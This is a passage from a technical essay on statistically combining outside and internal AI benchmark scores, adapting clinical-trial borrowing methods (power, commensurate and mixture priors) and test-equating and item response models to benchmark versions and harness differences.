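| They came from a recent trial with the same entry rules | Not met: the maintainers dropped 350 tasks and added 50 |
| The earlier trial measured outcomes in the same way | Not met: the harness differs, and the grading may differ too |
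| Their important characteristics had a similar distribution | Unknown: version 2 may be harder |
| The same organisation ran the trial, with largely the same investigators | Not met |
| Nothing else suggests that the results would differ | Doubtful: maintainers usually have a reason for replacing most of a benchmark |

Pocock's criteria, applied strictly, would rule out borrowing here. His requirement that both sets of results come from the same organisation also suits benchmarks poorly, since independence is one of the main reasons for wanting an outside score.

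Even when a trial met the conditions, Pocock did not assume that its patients were equivalent to the new ones. His model treats the difference between the old and new control groups' true means as a bias drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The analyst sets the variance, and a larger variance gives the old patients less weight. Murray, Hobbs and Carlin (2015), in *Combining Nonexchangeable Functional or Survival Data Sources in Oncology*, class this as static borrowing because the variation between sources is fixed beforehand. It is equivalent to a fixed discount, which the lab would still have to choose.

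### The commensurate prior

The commensurate prior keeps Pocock's bias term but treats its variance as unknown. Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues introduced it in *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information* (2011) because Bayesian methods can produce too many false positives, or longer and costlier trials, when old and new data conflict. Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin extended the method to a wider range of regression models in *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials* (2012).

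The power prior assumes that both sources measure the same θ. The commensurate prior gives the outside source its own true score, θ₀, and centres the target score on it:

θ | θ₀, τ ~ N(θ₀, 1/τ)

Here τ is a precision, the inverse of a variance, and is not the τ in Chen and Ibrahim's formula. The typical gap between the two true scores is 1/√τ, so as τ decreases, the scores go from closely tied to nearly independent.

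With normal approximations, the calculation for a known τ takes three steps:

1. The outside result puts θ₀ at about 0.70, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500 = 0.00042.
2. The prior for θ has the same centre, and its variance is 0.00042 + 1/τ.
3. The internal run gives 0.60 with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 = 0.0012. The posterior mean is the average of 0.70 and 0.60, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance.

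For a typical gap of 0.05, 1/τ is 0.0025 and the prior variance is 0.00292. The outside result then gets 29% of the weight, and the posterior mean is 0.629. As before, these calculations ignore the 150 anchor tasks that the two runs share.

| Typical gap (1/√τ) | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Chance above 65% | Equivalent a0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.670 | 63.2% to 70.7% | 85% | 0.81 |
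| 0.05 | 0.629 | 57.2% to 68.6% | 24% | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.610 | 54.6% to 67.5% | 11% | 0.04 |

The last column is 0.00042 divided by the prior variance.

The method becomes dynamic when τ has its own prior. Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin used a *spike-and-slab* prior. With probability p₀, τ takes a single very large value (the spike), which makes the two true scores almost equal. Otherwise, τ is drawn uniformly from a range of small values (the slab), and the outside score has little influence. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards whichever part better fits the observed gap. Murray and colleagues compare this to a method of choosing regression variables in which each coefficient is either very close to zero or almost unconstrained.

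In a simplified version, suppose the spike is a typical gap of 1 point and the slab is a single typical gap of 10 points. The observed 10-point gap is then about 4.6 times as probable under the slab as under the spike.

| Starting probability of the spike | Updated probability | Posterior mean | Chance above 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 61.2% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 62.1% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 65.0% | 60% |

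In every row the data have moved probability away from the spike, as they should, but the lab's decision on safeguards still changes with the starting probability, p₀. Murray and colleagues warn that p₀ can matter a good deal, although they found that modest changes to the spike and slab values matter little. They recommend choosing p₀ by simulation, for instance by calculating the mean squared error over a range of likely true gaps. The influence of p₀ fades as the new study gets larger.

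Default settings do not replace that work. The hdbayes package, which Alt and colleagues wrote for these methods, by default puts 10% of the prior probability on a spike at τ = 200 and 90% on a slab that favours values below about 3. The package's example and *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* both model success rates on the log-odds scale, log(θ/(1 − θ)). Near a score of 65%, a τ of 200 corresponds to a typical gap of 1.6 points, and a τ of 3 to a typical gap of 13 points. With these defaults, the running example would end with about 3% on the spike. Even if the lab had scored exactly 70%, the spike's probability would have risen only from 10% to about 25%. Alt and colleagues say that these settings depend on the problem. For benchmarks, the defaults lead to almost no borrowing.

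The commensurate prior has an advantage over a single discount because each quantity can have its own τ. Murray and colleagues used scans of healthy liver tissue to help estimate how blood measurements change over time in cancerous tissue. The average curves for blood volume and blood flow were similar in the two tissues, but those for a third measurement differed substantially. If an evaluator publishes benchmark scores by subject, they may likewise be good evidence about mathematics questions but poor evidence about tasks that depend on the harness's tools.

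### Why one outside result says so little about τ

τ describes how widely the gaps between sources vary, and the lab has seen one gap. Estimating a spread from a single draw is close to impossible. The observed 10 points fit best with a typical gap of about 9 points, but they are nearly as probable if the typical gap is 5 points or 20. The best-fitting value makes them only 1.3 times as probable as the first of these and 1.4 times as probable as the second. Yet a typical gap of 5 points corresponds to a discount of 0.14, and one of 20 points to a discount of 0.01.

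Agreement is weak evidence too, because two sources that typically differ by 10 points will sometimes give the same score by chance. If the lab had scored 70%, matching the evaluator, the data would have favoured the 1-point spike over the 10-point slab by a factor of only 2.7. A lab that started at even odds would end with a 73% probability on the spike.

Running more tasks does not solve this problem. With a million tasks in each run, the lab would know that the gap was exactly 10 points and would have no need to borrow from the outside results, but it would still be judging how large gaps usually are from a single gap.

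Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin call between-study variability "notoriously difficult" to assess from a small number of earlier studies, and they developed their priors partly as an alternative to assuming that old and new data are the same. A spike-and-slab prior makes the problem manageable by restricting τ to a few kinds of value, but the restriction comes from the analyst, not the data. Alt and colleagues similarly advise that in hierarchical models, the prior on the spread between studies generally can't be wide unless there are many earlier data sets, say ten or more, which they note is rarely the case.

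It is rarer still for benchmarks, where a lab is lucky to find even one outside result for its model. The prior on τ will therefore largely determine the answer, and a lab that wanted to avoid guessing a0 will have to guess p₀ instead.

Scores for earlier models can inform the prior for τ as well as guide a fixed discount. If both parties had tested ten such models, each keeping its own conditions unchanged, and sampling error were small, the differences between their scores would determine the typical gap to within roughly a quarter of its value. This helps only if the two harnesses affect the new model's scores much as they affected the earlier ones.

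### Putting a distribution on a0

The *normalized power prior* applies the same idea to the power prior by treating a0 as unknown. The lab gives a0 a prior distribution, often uniform between 0 and 1, and estimates a0 and θ together from the data.

Ibrahim and Chen originally did this by multiplying the power prior by a prior for a0. Ye, Han and colleagues (2022) explain a serious flaw in this method in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*. A likelihood is defined only up to a constant multiple. The lab can write the outside likelihood as the probability of one particular list of 500 outcomes, or as the probability of 350 successes in any order, which is larger by a huge constant factor. This constant is raised to the power a0, so it cancels when a0 is fixed but changes how probable each discount looks when a0 varies.

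The remedy is to divide by the total area under the discounted likelihood, which also depends on a0:

π(θ, a0 | D₀) ∝ π(a0) × L(θ | D₀)^a0 π₀(θ) / C(a0), where C(a0) = ∫ L(θ | D₀)^a0 π₀(θ) dθ

Any constant in the likelihood now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Dividing by C(a0) also ensures that the outside data alone cannot change the distribution of a0, so the lab learns about the discount only by comparing its own result with the outside one.

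For most models C(a0) needs heavy computation, but success counts have an exact formula. With flat priors for both θ and a0, the distribution of a0 after both runs is

π(a0 | both runs) ∝ B(350a0 + 121, 150a0 + 81) / B(350a0 + 1, 150a0 + 1)

where B is the beta function, the normalizing constant of the beta distribution.

In the running example, this distribution peaks at about 0.05 but has a long tail and a mean of 0.34. The posterior mean for the target score is 63.8%, and the chance that it exceeds 65% is about 40%. Without the normalizing constant, the mean discount would be about 0.003 if the lab wrote the outside data as a list of outcomes and about 0.11 if it wrote them as a total. The data are the same in both cases, so neither value is credible.

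Ye and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the most probable value of a0 is 1 whenever the two sources have the same average. Users of the method want this behaviour, but the distribution favours values near 1 less strongly than its peak suggests. If the lab had scored exactly 70%, in perfect agreement with the outside results, the mean of a0 would be only about 0.56, against 0.50 before the lab saw any data. A 10-point conflict lowers the mean only to 0.34. Theoretical work on a0 shows that large samples in both data sets do not remove this difficulty.

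Drawing on experience with clinical data, Neelon (2010) reports in *Bayesian analysis using power priors* that the method may also discount much more than the analyst wants in large data sets with several parameters, and suggests considering a fixed a0 based on expert opinion. Murray and colleagues likewise say that power priors with an unknown a0 tend to discount too much, even when the two data sets are identical.

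### The robust mixture prior

A *robust mixture prior* combines two priors, one based on the outside evidence and one vague, each with a starting probability. The best-known version is the robust meta-analytic-predictive prior of Schmidli and colleagues (2014). Its informative part comes from a hierarchical model of the earlier studies, which predicts the true value in a new study while allowing for variation between studies. The vague part protects the estimate if the new study is unlike all the earlier ones.

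One outside result is not enough to estimate how much studies vary, so the example below uses that result at full weight as a simpler informative part. The vague part is uniform between 0 and 1, and each part starts with a weight of 0.5.

The weights change according to how well each part predicted the lab's score. The informative part expects a score near 70%, with a variance of 0.00042 + 0.0012. At 60%, its predictive density is 0.45. The uniform part has a density of 1 everywhere. The informative part's new weight is therefore

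0.5 × 0.45 / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.31

If the lab had scored 65%, the informative part's density would have been about 4.5 and its weight would have risen to 0.82. The next table compares this response with a fixed discount of 0.2. Both columns of estimates use normal approximations, which differ from the exact results by less than a point.

| Lab's score | Weight on the informative part | Mixture estimate | Estimate at a0 = 0.2 |
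|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.91 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 65% | 0.82 | 68.0% | 66.8% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 62.3% | 63.6% |
| 55% | 0.01 | 55.1% | 60.6% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 50.0% | 57.5% |

Dynamic borrowing behaves here as its supporters say it should. When the gap is 5 points, which could easily be chance, the lab borrows a lot from the outside result. At 15 points, the outside result has almost no influence, whereas the fixed discount still adds more than 5 points to the lab's score.

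The drawback is that the mixture estimate can be less stable than the lab's own score. When the lab's score rises 5 points, from 55% to 60%, the mixture estimate rises 7.2 points. The standard error of the lab's run is 3.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce a 5-point change in the lab's score.

A single estimate can also mislead when the gap is in the middle of the range. For the lab's actual score of 60%, the posterior has two peaks of almost equal height, one near 60% and the other near 67%, and its mean of 62.3% lies between them. The lab would do better to report that the score is probably about 60% if the outside test differs from its own and about 67% if it doesn't, with odds of roughly 7 to 3 in favour of the lower figure. The chance that the target score exceeds 65% is about 34%.

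The width of the vague part affects how much weight the informative part gets. Suppose the lab's engineers are confident that the score is between 40% and 90%, and make the vague prior uniform over that range. Its density there is 2 instead of 1, so it predicts the lab's score better, and the informative part's weight falls from 0.31 to 0.18. A very wide vague prior spreads its probability over so many values that it predicts none of them well, so the informative part keeps a large weight even when the two sources conflict.

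### Capping the outside source's weight

Wang, Wu and Chen (2026), three statisticians at the FDA, developed *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, which deals with this dependence on the vague prior. They start from the fact that the initial weight in a robust mixture does not cap the final weight. In the running example, an initial weight of 0.5 can rise to 0.91 when the scores match.

They replace the vague part with an analysis of the internal run alone, and measure how well the outside result agrees with it. They then divide that measure by the highest value it could have taken for any internal result. The standardized measure cannot exceed 1, so the outside source's weight can only stay at its starting value or fall. For normal data, the rule is

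odds after the run = odds before the run × exp(−Z²/2)

where Z is the gap divided by its standard error. The odds keep 61% of their starting value when Z is 1, and 15% when Z is 1.96.

The running example's gap of 10 points has a standard error of 4 points, so Z is about 2.5 and the odds fall to about 5% of their starting value. With a cap of 0.5, the outside result ends with a weight of 0.04, and the estimate is 60.3%. For a 5-point gap, the weight would be 0.31. The robust mixture gives much higher weights, 0.31 for the 10-point gap and 0.82 for the 5-point gap, although both methods started at 0.5. The results differ only because the starting number means something different in each method. A cap of 0.91 would reproduce the mixture's results.

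Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a redesign of an asthma trial in adolescents that borrows from results in adults. The smallest trial they found with 90% power and a false positive rate of at most 5% had 221 adolescents and a cap of 0.649. Three robust mixtures tuned to the same requirements also needed 221 patients and led to nearly identical decisions, but their starting weights were 0.125, 0.043 and 0.0014, depending on how wide the vague part was. Even with a starting weight of 0.0014, the adult data might end up with half the weight, which a regulator would not guess from the starting weight alone.

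The same example shows how much the result can still depend on the cap. In a trial of this size, an adolescent result reported from the original study would fail a conventional test, because it is 1.67 standard errors from zero and the usual threshold is 1.96. With borrowing, the adult evidence gets a weight of about 0.50, and the probability of a benefit is 97.6%, just above the required 97.5%. With a cap below about 0.626, the drug would have failed. The cap of 0.649 also lets the adult data count as up to 474 adolescents, more than twice the number in the trial. Wang and colleagues cite guidance that borrowed information should not overwhelm the new data, but capping the weight does not ensure this by itself.

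They do not claim that their method makes better decisions than a carefully tuned mixture. Its advantage is that the lab and a regulator can both understand and agree on the cap, which matters a good deal to a developer that must justify its evaluation to outsiders. The method's authors also state that it controls borrowing only after someone has judged the two populations comparable and made sure that both studies estimate the same quantity. For benchmarks, the hard part is making that judgement about versions and harnesses.

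### Different methods on the same data

If the data really set the discount, different dynamic methods should give similar answers. Chen, Santos and colleagues tested several on the same patients. One example is a trial of interferon in 426 people with high-risk melanoma. The outside source is an earlier trial in 262 people, which had shown a larger benefit. The table gives the estimated increase in the share of patients alive without a relapse after two years, using one of their two survival models.

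| Method | Estimated benefit | 95% interval | Probability of any benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 5.3 points | −4.2 to 14.5 | 87% |
| Commensurate prior | 5.4 points | −3.8 to 14.6 | 88% |
| Hierarchical model | 5.4 points | −3.8 to 14.6 | 88% |
| Power prior, a0 = 0.5 | 7.5 points | −0.6 to 15.5 | 97% |
| Normalized power prior | 8.0 points | 0.3 to 15.7 | 98% |

The commensurate prior borrowed almost nothing, while the normalized power prior borrowed enough to move the whole interval above zero. Chen and colleagues had linked only the effects of patient characteristics across the two trials and left the underlying relapse rates separate, and those rates largely determine the estimated benefit. Linking the rates as well could have given a different result, so this comparison doesn't show that commensurate priors are always cautious. The survival model mattered too, because under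 the alternative model the normalized power prior's interval included zero.

In their other example, the pair of AZT trials that Chen and Ibrahim had used, all the dynamic methods gave narrower intervals than an analysis of the new trial alone. The robust mixture's intervals were wider than those of the normalized power prior. The narrowest came from the *latent exchangeability prior*, which sorts patients in the old trial into those who resemble patients in the new trial and those who don't.

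Nobody knows the true effects in these trials, so the comparison shows that the methods give different answers but not which is closest to the truth. Chen and colleagues did not study error rates. They conclude that comparatively little is known about how to choose the prior for a0 in the normalized power prior, or the prior for the variation between studies in the robust mixture. Those choices determine the result when there is only one outside source.

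The running example leads to the same conclusion. The chance that the target score exceeds 65% is about 40% under the normalized power prior, 34% under the robust mixture with equal starting weights, 25% under the simplified spike-and-slab prior at even odds, and 11% under Standardized Dynamic Borrowing with a cap of 0.5. A lab that acts only when this chance is above 50% would not act under any of the four methods, but a lab with a 30% threshold would act under the first two.

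Dynamic borrowing is therefore better than a fixed discount at rejecting an outside result that is badly wrong, and it lets the lab commit to that rejection in advance. For moderate gaps, which are more common, it mostly replaces the choice of a0 with the choice of another setting. The lab should make that choice just as carefully, by working out the weight and the decision for every score it might plausibly get.

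These methods also assume that the outside score has no predictable bias, which is often wrong for benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe the commensurate prior as treating the target as a "non-systematically biased" version of the source, meaning that the target is as likely to be above the source as below it. The power prior and the informative part of the mixture are likewise centred on the outside score. If the evaluator's harness allows retries and the lab's does not, an engineer can predict which score will be higher, and perhaps by how much. Subtracting the expected effect of the retries would bring the outside score closer to the target, and the lab could then give it more weight.

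## Adjusting for known differences before borrowing

A lab that knows why an outside score is too high can correct the score before deciding how much weight to give it. For example, the lab can estimate how much the evaluator's retries raised the score and subtract that amount. It then has to discount the result only for the differences it cannot explain.

If an earlier trial's patients were older, medical statisticians would adjust for age and then consider how far the adjusted results might still differ, rather than discount the trial for the age difference alone. The review by Wang and colleagues includes many methods that first adjust the outside data for recorded patient characteristics, then apply a power prior, a commensurate prior or a mixture. A correction is also easier to check than a discount. For example, anyone can measure how much retries add to benchmark scores by running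 a few models with and without them.

### Splitting the gap with anchor tasks

Exam boards have a similar problem every year, when new students take a new edition of a test. If scores rise, the students may be better or the questions easier. Adjusting scores so that they mean the same on both editions is called *equating*. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) point out in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that an error in the adjustment can affect every candidate's score.

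*Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, lists a standard design in which two groups of students each take their own edition of a test, plus a set of questions common to both. The common questions show how the groups differ, and the rest of the gap in scores reflects the difficulty of the editions. In the running example, the same model takes both tests, so the anchor tasks show the effect of the test conditions instead.

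| Tasks | Outside run solved | Internal run solved |
|---|---|---|
| 150 anchor tasks | 105 (70%) | 93 (62%) |
| 350 tasks only in version 1 | 245 (70%) | – |
| 50 tasks only in version 2 | – | 27 (54%) |
| Whole version | 350 of 500 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

On the anchor tasks, which are identical in both runs, the lab's score is 8 points lower, so 8 points of the gap come from test conditions. The other 2 points come from the changed tasks. The new tasks lowered the lab's score from 62% on the anchors to 60% overall. Dropping 350 old tasks made no difference, because the evaluator's run solved 70% of those and 70% of the anchors.

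The 8-point difference between the runs and the 2-point effect of the changed tasks are both imprecise. Suppose the two runs disagreed on 30 anchor tasks, with the evaluator's run solving 21 of them and the lab's run solving the other 9. The standard error of the 8-point difference is then about 3.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between 1 and 15 points. If the lab had only the two anchor totals, it would have to treat them as independent samples, and the standard error would be about 5.5 points. The 2-point effect has a standard error of about 2 points, so the new tasks may not be harder.

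The split also assumes that the harness has the same effect on old and new tasks. The lab cannot check this because nobody has run the new tasks in the evaluator's harness. If the new tasks need a web browser that only the evaluator's harness supplies, for example, the evaluator's run might have solved 37 of the 50 and scored 71% on version 2. Test conditions would then account for 11 points, and version 2 would be a point easier than version 1.

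Task-by-task results can give some warning of this. If most of the anchor tasks solved only in the evaluator's run need a browser, the 8 points come from a missing tool, and the effect on version 2 depends on how many new tasks need a browser. Test designers call this *differential item functioning*, meaning that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

Even an unchanged question can become harder when the test around it changes. In 1986, the US national reading assessment recorded steep drops among some students. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that most of an expert panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration, though one member thought the declines were real. The panel also suspected that the changes had hurt poorer students more. If so, a single correction for everyone would have been wrong. A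 later analysis found only a slight decline and concluded that the larger drops probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Its advice, quoted in Education Week (1990), was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." A benchmark task with the same wording but a new time limit or grader is therefore a doubtful anchor for comparing results.

### Why the correction needs other models

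Subtracting the 8 and 2 points from the outside score and then combining the result with the lab's own score would count the lab's run twice and make the estimate look more precise than it is. Both corrections come from that run, so the adjusted outside score, 70 − 8 − 2 = 60, equals the lab's score and would have done so whatever the lab had measured.

The split is still useful for diagnosis because it shows that most of the gap comes from how the two parties ran the test. That gives the lab a reason to inspect its own harness. But to get new evidence about the target score, the lab has to estimate the corrections from other models.

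*Item response theory*, the usual statistical model for equating, makes this possible. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability A and each question a difficulty d, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(d − A))

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. A lab could use the model to link two benchmark versions in three steps:

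1. It collects task-by-task results for many models on each version, including the anchor tasks.
2. It fits an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task. Only the differences between A and d matter, so separate fits could put the two versions on scales that are shifted relative to each other. Giving each anchor task the same difficulty in both versions removes the shift.
3. It estimates the new model's ability from the outside result, calculates the chance of success on each version 2 task, and averages these chances to get a predicted score.

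This predicts the score under the evaluator's conditions. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the harness by writing A as the sum of a model ability and a harness ability. The same pairing of model and harness rarely appears on several leaderboards, but each model and each harness often does, so separating the two abilities makes it possible to combine four coding benchmarks. The sum can also be used to predict results for untested combinations.

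The 50 new tasks also need difficulty estimates, and a lab may have no earlier results on them. Ge and colleagues estimate a task's difficulty from its description, reference solution and tests. On all four benchmarks, using these estimates predicted success on unseen tasks better than using each agent's average success rate as the prediction.

Working on the ability scale matters most for very high or very low scores. If all the anchor tasks were equally hard, the drop from 70% to 62% would be 0.36 units of ability. For a model scoring 96%, the same 0.36 units would lower the score by less than 2 points, so a lab that subtracted 8 points would badly overcorrect.

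### Whether a harness helps every model equally

Adding the two abilities assumes that a harness helps every model by the same amount. Bulut (2026) tested this assumption in *Model or Scaffold?*, using 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified (500 software repair tasks) and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Bulut added a term for each pairing of model and harness. These terms would all be zero if the effects added up.

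The effect of the model-harness pairing was small but not zero on both benchmarks. Among SWE-bench runs where models and harnesses overlapped enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the harness for 14% and the pairing for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. Individual pairings can still be large exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's harness, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that harness, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

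Bulut then predicted how runs would score from their model and harness alone, before using any of their results. The table gives the average error in points for new pairings whose model and harness had each appeared in other runs.

| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Item response model with harness effects | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Average of the same model's other runs | 7.2 | 4.9 |
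| Model average plus harness average, minus overall average | 13.7 | 12.1 |

Corrections helped less here than the small pairing term would lead one to expect. Adjusting for the harness improved on averaging the same model's other scores by less than a point on one benchmark and not at all on the other. The simple correction in the last row was far worse than no correction, probably because a harness that teams mostly use with strong models has a high average whether or not it helps.

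No correction for named differences can remove all of the error. When Bulut predicted a SWE-bench run whose exact pairing had already appeared, the average error was still 4.6 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true ability only 58% of the time. Submissions with the same labels can still differ in harness version, number of attempts or prompts.

Average errors of 4.1 and 7.4 points correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 9 points. Chen and Ibrahim's formula would then give the 500 outside tasks a discount of about 0.14 or 0.05, even after correction. I applied the errors from Bulut's leaderboards to the running example, and a lab with better records of its test conditions might do better.

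### Borrowing from a corrected score

Suppose the lab and the evaluator had each tested several earlier models under their own conditions, and the evaluator's scores on version 1 averaged 9 points higher than the lab's on version 2. The lab would correct the evaluator's 70% to 61% before running the new model. Suppose also that the true gap typically differs from 9 points by about 5 points, in line with Bulut's better result. The table compares borrowing from the raw and corrected scores at the same discount, again treating the two runs as independent.

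| | Raw outside score | Corrected outside score |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the prior | 70% | 61% |
| Discount | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Posterior mean | 62.9% | 60.3% |
| 95% interval | 57.2% to 68.6% | 54.6% to 66.0% |
| Chance above 65% | 24% | 5% |

The intervals are equally wide, so the correction moves the estimate without making it look more certain. The correction also lets the lab use more of the outside evidence. A lab that knew the usual size of the gap but ignored its direction would have to allow for a typical gap of about 10 points, so its discount would be 0.04 instead of 0.14.

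The lab could reach the same 61% by borrowing the difference between two models' scores. If the evaluator scored the new model 6 points higher than an older one, and the older one scored 55% in the lab's own test, the lab would predict 55 + 6 = 61%. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for clinical trials. Untreated patients in two studies may improve by different amounts, for reasons not captured by their recorded characteristics. Borrowing the difference between the treatment and control groups can therefore be safer than borrowing the treated patients' results alone.

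### Covariates in clinical borrowing

Clinical trials rarely have anything like an anchor task, because the same patient seldom takes part in both studies. Statisticians adjust for covariates instead. In a regression, each covariate has a coefficient for its effect on the outcome, and an intercept sets the overall level. Because a commensurate prior can give each quantity its own τ, Chen and colleagues centre each current coefficient separately on its outside counterpart:

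βⱼ ~ N(β₀ⱼ, 1/τⱼ)

A lab could then borrow heavily from the outside results when estimating, for example, how much a higher token limit helps, but only lightly when estimating the overall level. Each τⱼ needs to be chosen carefully because its size depends on the units of the covariate. A value that implies close agreement when the limit is measured in thousands of tokens would not mean the same thing when it is measured in single tokens.

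Some analyses borrow no information about the outcome's overall level. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) borrows covariate effects from a study that recorded whether patients had fallen, for a study with a continuous outcome. It leaves out the intercepts because there was no reason to expect the levels to match.

For benchmarks, a lab can do the equivalent by borrowing the task difficulties and estimating the model's ability entirely from its own run. Bulut's results suggest that this works well. With difficulties estimated from other SWE-bench runs, a test of 25 tasks, each chosen to suit the ability estimated so far, missed a run's full score by 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.0 points for the plain success rate on 25 random tasks. If the public difficulties are sound, the lab gains precision without trusting anyone else's score for its model.

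A *propensity score* summarizes a patient's recorded characteristics as one number, the estimated probability that a patient with those characteristics belongs to the current study. Statisticians pool the patients from both studies to estimate the scores. They then either keep only the outside patients whose scores best match those of current patients or give those outside patients more weight. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of the AZT trials, matching reduced the outside group from 822 patients to 103.

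The same idea can correct for a different mix of tasks. Suppose 20% of the tasks in a benchmark's old version are hard, compared with 40% in the new version. On the old version, a model solved 50% of the hard tasks and 75% of the others, or 70% overall. Giving each hard task a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 0.75 reproduces the new mix and lowers the score to 65%.

Some methods use a commensurate prior after matching or weighting. Chen and colleagues explain that both steps are useful because, without matching, a dynamic prior may borrow too much from unsuitable patients or reject suitable ones along with them. In one simulation they cite, the latent exchangeability prior lost its advantage as unsuitable patients were added to a fixed number of suitable ones. But matching deals only with characteristics that the studies recorded at the start. For example, matching on age or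 disease severity would not reveal whether doctors have become better at giving the standard treatment since the older trial.

### When the adjustment is impossible

All these methods need *overlap*, meaning that both sources contain comparable cases. With a single outside result, the sources don't overlap on harness, because every outside attempt used the evaluator's harness and every internal attempt used the lab's. Reweighting the outside attempts can therefore correct for the mix of tasks but not for the harness. A correction for the harness has to come from anchor tasks or other models.

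Public leaderboards often lack overlap too. Of the 111 models in Bulut's SWE-bench data, 93 appear in only one harness. Across all runs, the harness seems to account for 38% of the variance in ability, but Bulut distrusts this figure because, for most runs, the split between model and harness effects comes from the statistical model's assumptions rather than the data.

| Method | What the lab needs | When it cannot be done |
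|---|---|---|
| Anchor-task linking | Task-by-task results from both runs, and enough unchanged tasks | The evaluator publishes only a total, or no tasks carry over |
| Regression on covariates | Recorded settings that vary within at least one source | Settings are missing, or each source used only one |
| Propensity-score weighting | Task features and results for each task, with similar tasks in both versions | The new version has kinds of task that the old one lacks |
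| Linking through shared models | Several models with scores on both versions | The new version is too recent |

Most published results omit even basic settings, so the second method will often be impossible to use. *Dynamic borrowing from historical controls via the synthetic prior with covariates* (2024) notes that commensurate priors with covariates also usually require data on individual patients. A leaderboard total, like a trial's summary, doesn't provide data at that level.

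Task-level files also need checking. In two of Bulut's SWE-bench runs, the files did not match the reported scores. One file marked every task as unsolved, although the reported score was 69.6%. Including these two runs would have increased the estimated variance of the pairing term more than fivefold.

Meeting these requirements does not prove that the adjusted sources are comparable. Lin, Tarp and Evans (2024), in *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation*, point out that outside data alone cannot disprove comparability. A large gap between the outside data and the trial suggests that some assumption is wrong, but does not show which one. Likewise, a lab that still sees a gap after correction will not know which estimate is wrong, the one for the harness effect or the one for the new tasks' difficulty.

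### Linking benchmarks through the models that took them

Two benchmarks with no tasks in common can be linked through models that have taken both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that either common questions or common test-takers can serve as anchors, and that the same AI model can take any number of tests.

The best-known application to AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

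expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models scored on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to connect the benchmarks.

The index now covers 41 benchmarks and places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's example of two benchmarks with equal difficulty but different slopes, a model at 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 140 should score 39% and 25%. A lab could apply the same method to two versions of a benchmark. It would estimate each version's difficulty and slope from models tested on both, then use those estimates to calculate the expected score on version 2.

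This method needs only total scores, which makes it practical for public data, but total scores don't show differences in test conditions. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations with consistent setups, whereas the scores it collects from elsewhere often come from different harnesses. The formula has no harness term, so these differences add noise or distort the estimates. In the current version, Epoch AI initially assumes that scores near 50% typically miss their expected value by about 10 points, then uses the data to update this figure for each benchmark. If the figure stayed at 10 points, a predicted score should get very little weight.

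A single capability number also misses specialised strengths. In Ho and colleagues' fit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skills instead of one, because most people do very well on abstract puzzles and poorly on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

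According to *Population Invariance of Score Linking* (Dorans, 2003), such a link should not depend strongly on the group used to estimate it. To check this, a lab could link the two versions once with weaker models and once with stronger ones. If the two links' predictions for its new model differ by several points, the link is not good enough for a decision that depends on a 5-point difference.

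At least one developer has linked internal and public results on a large scale. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built its own version of the index with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the two sets, so Anthropic's index values are not directly comparable with the public ones.

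### Using other models' results as a prior

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses results from other models to shorten a new test. Its prior contains the other models' average result on each question and a measure of which questions they tend to get right or wrong together. ProEval then picks the questions whose answers will most reduce its uncertainty about the total score. After each answer, it updates its predictions for all the remaining questions.

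With answers to 1% of the questions, ProEval estimated the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of law questions to within 0.6 points, while estimates from random samples of the same size were off by 6.3 points on average. This prior requires other models' results on the same questions, which a lab would often have for anchor tasks but not for newly written ones.

When no model has been run on a benchmark, ProEval has to estimate which questions are alike from their wording. One version of the method still beat random sampling on six of nine data sets, but on DICES, a set of safety judgements, its error was 26 points, compared with 10 for random sampling.

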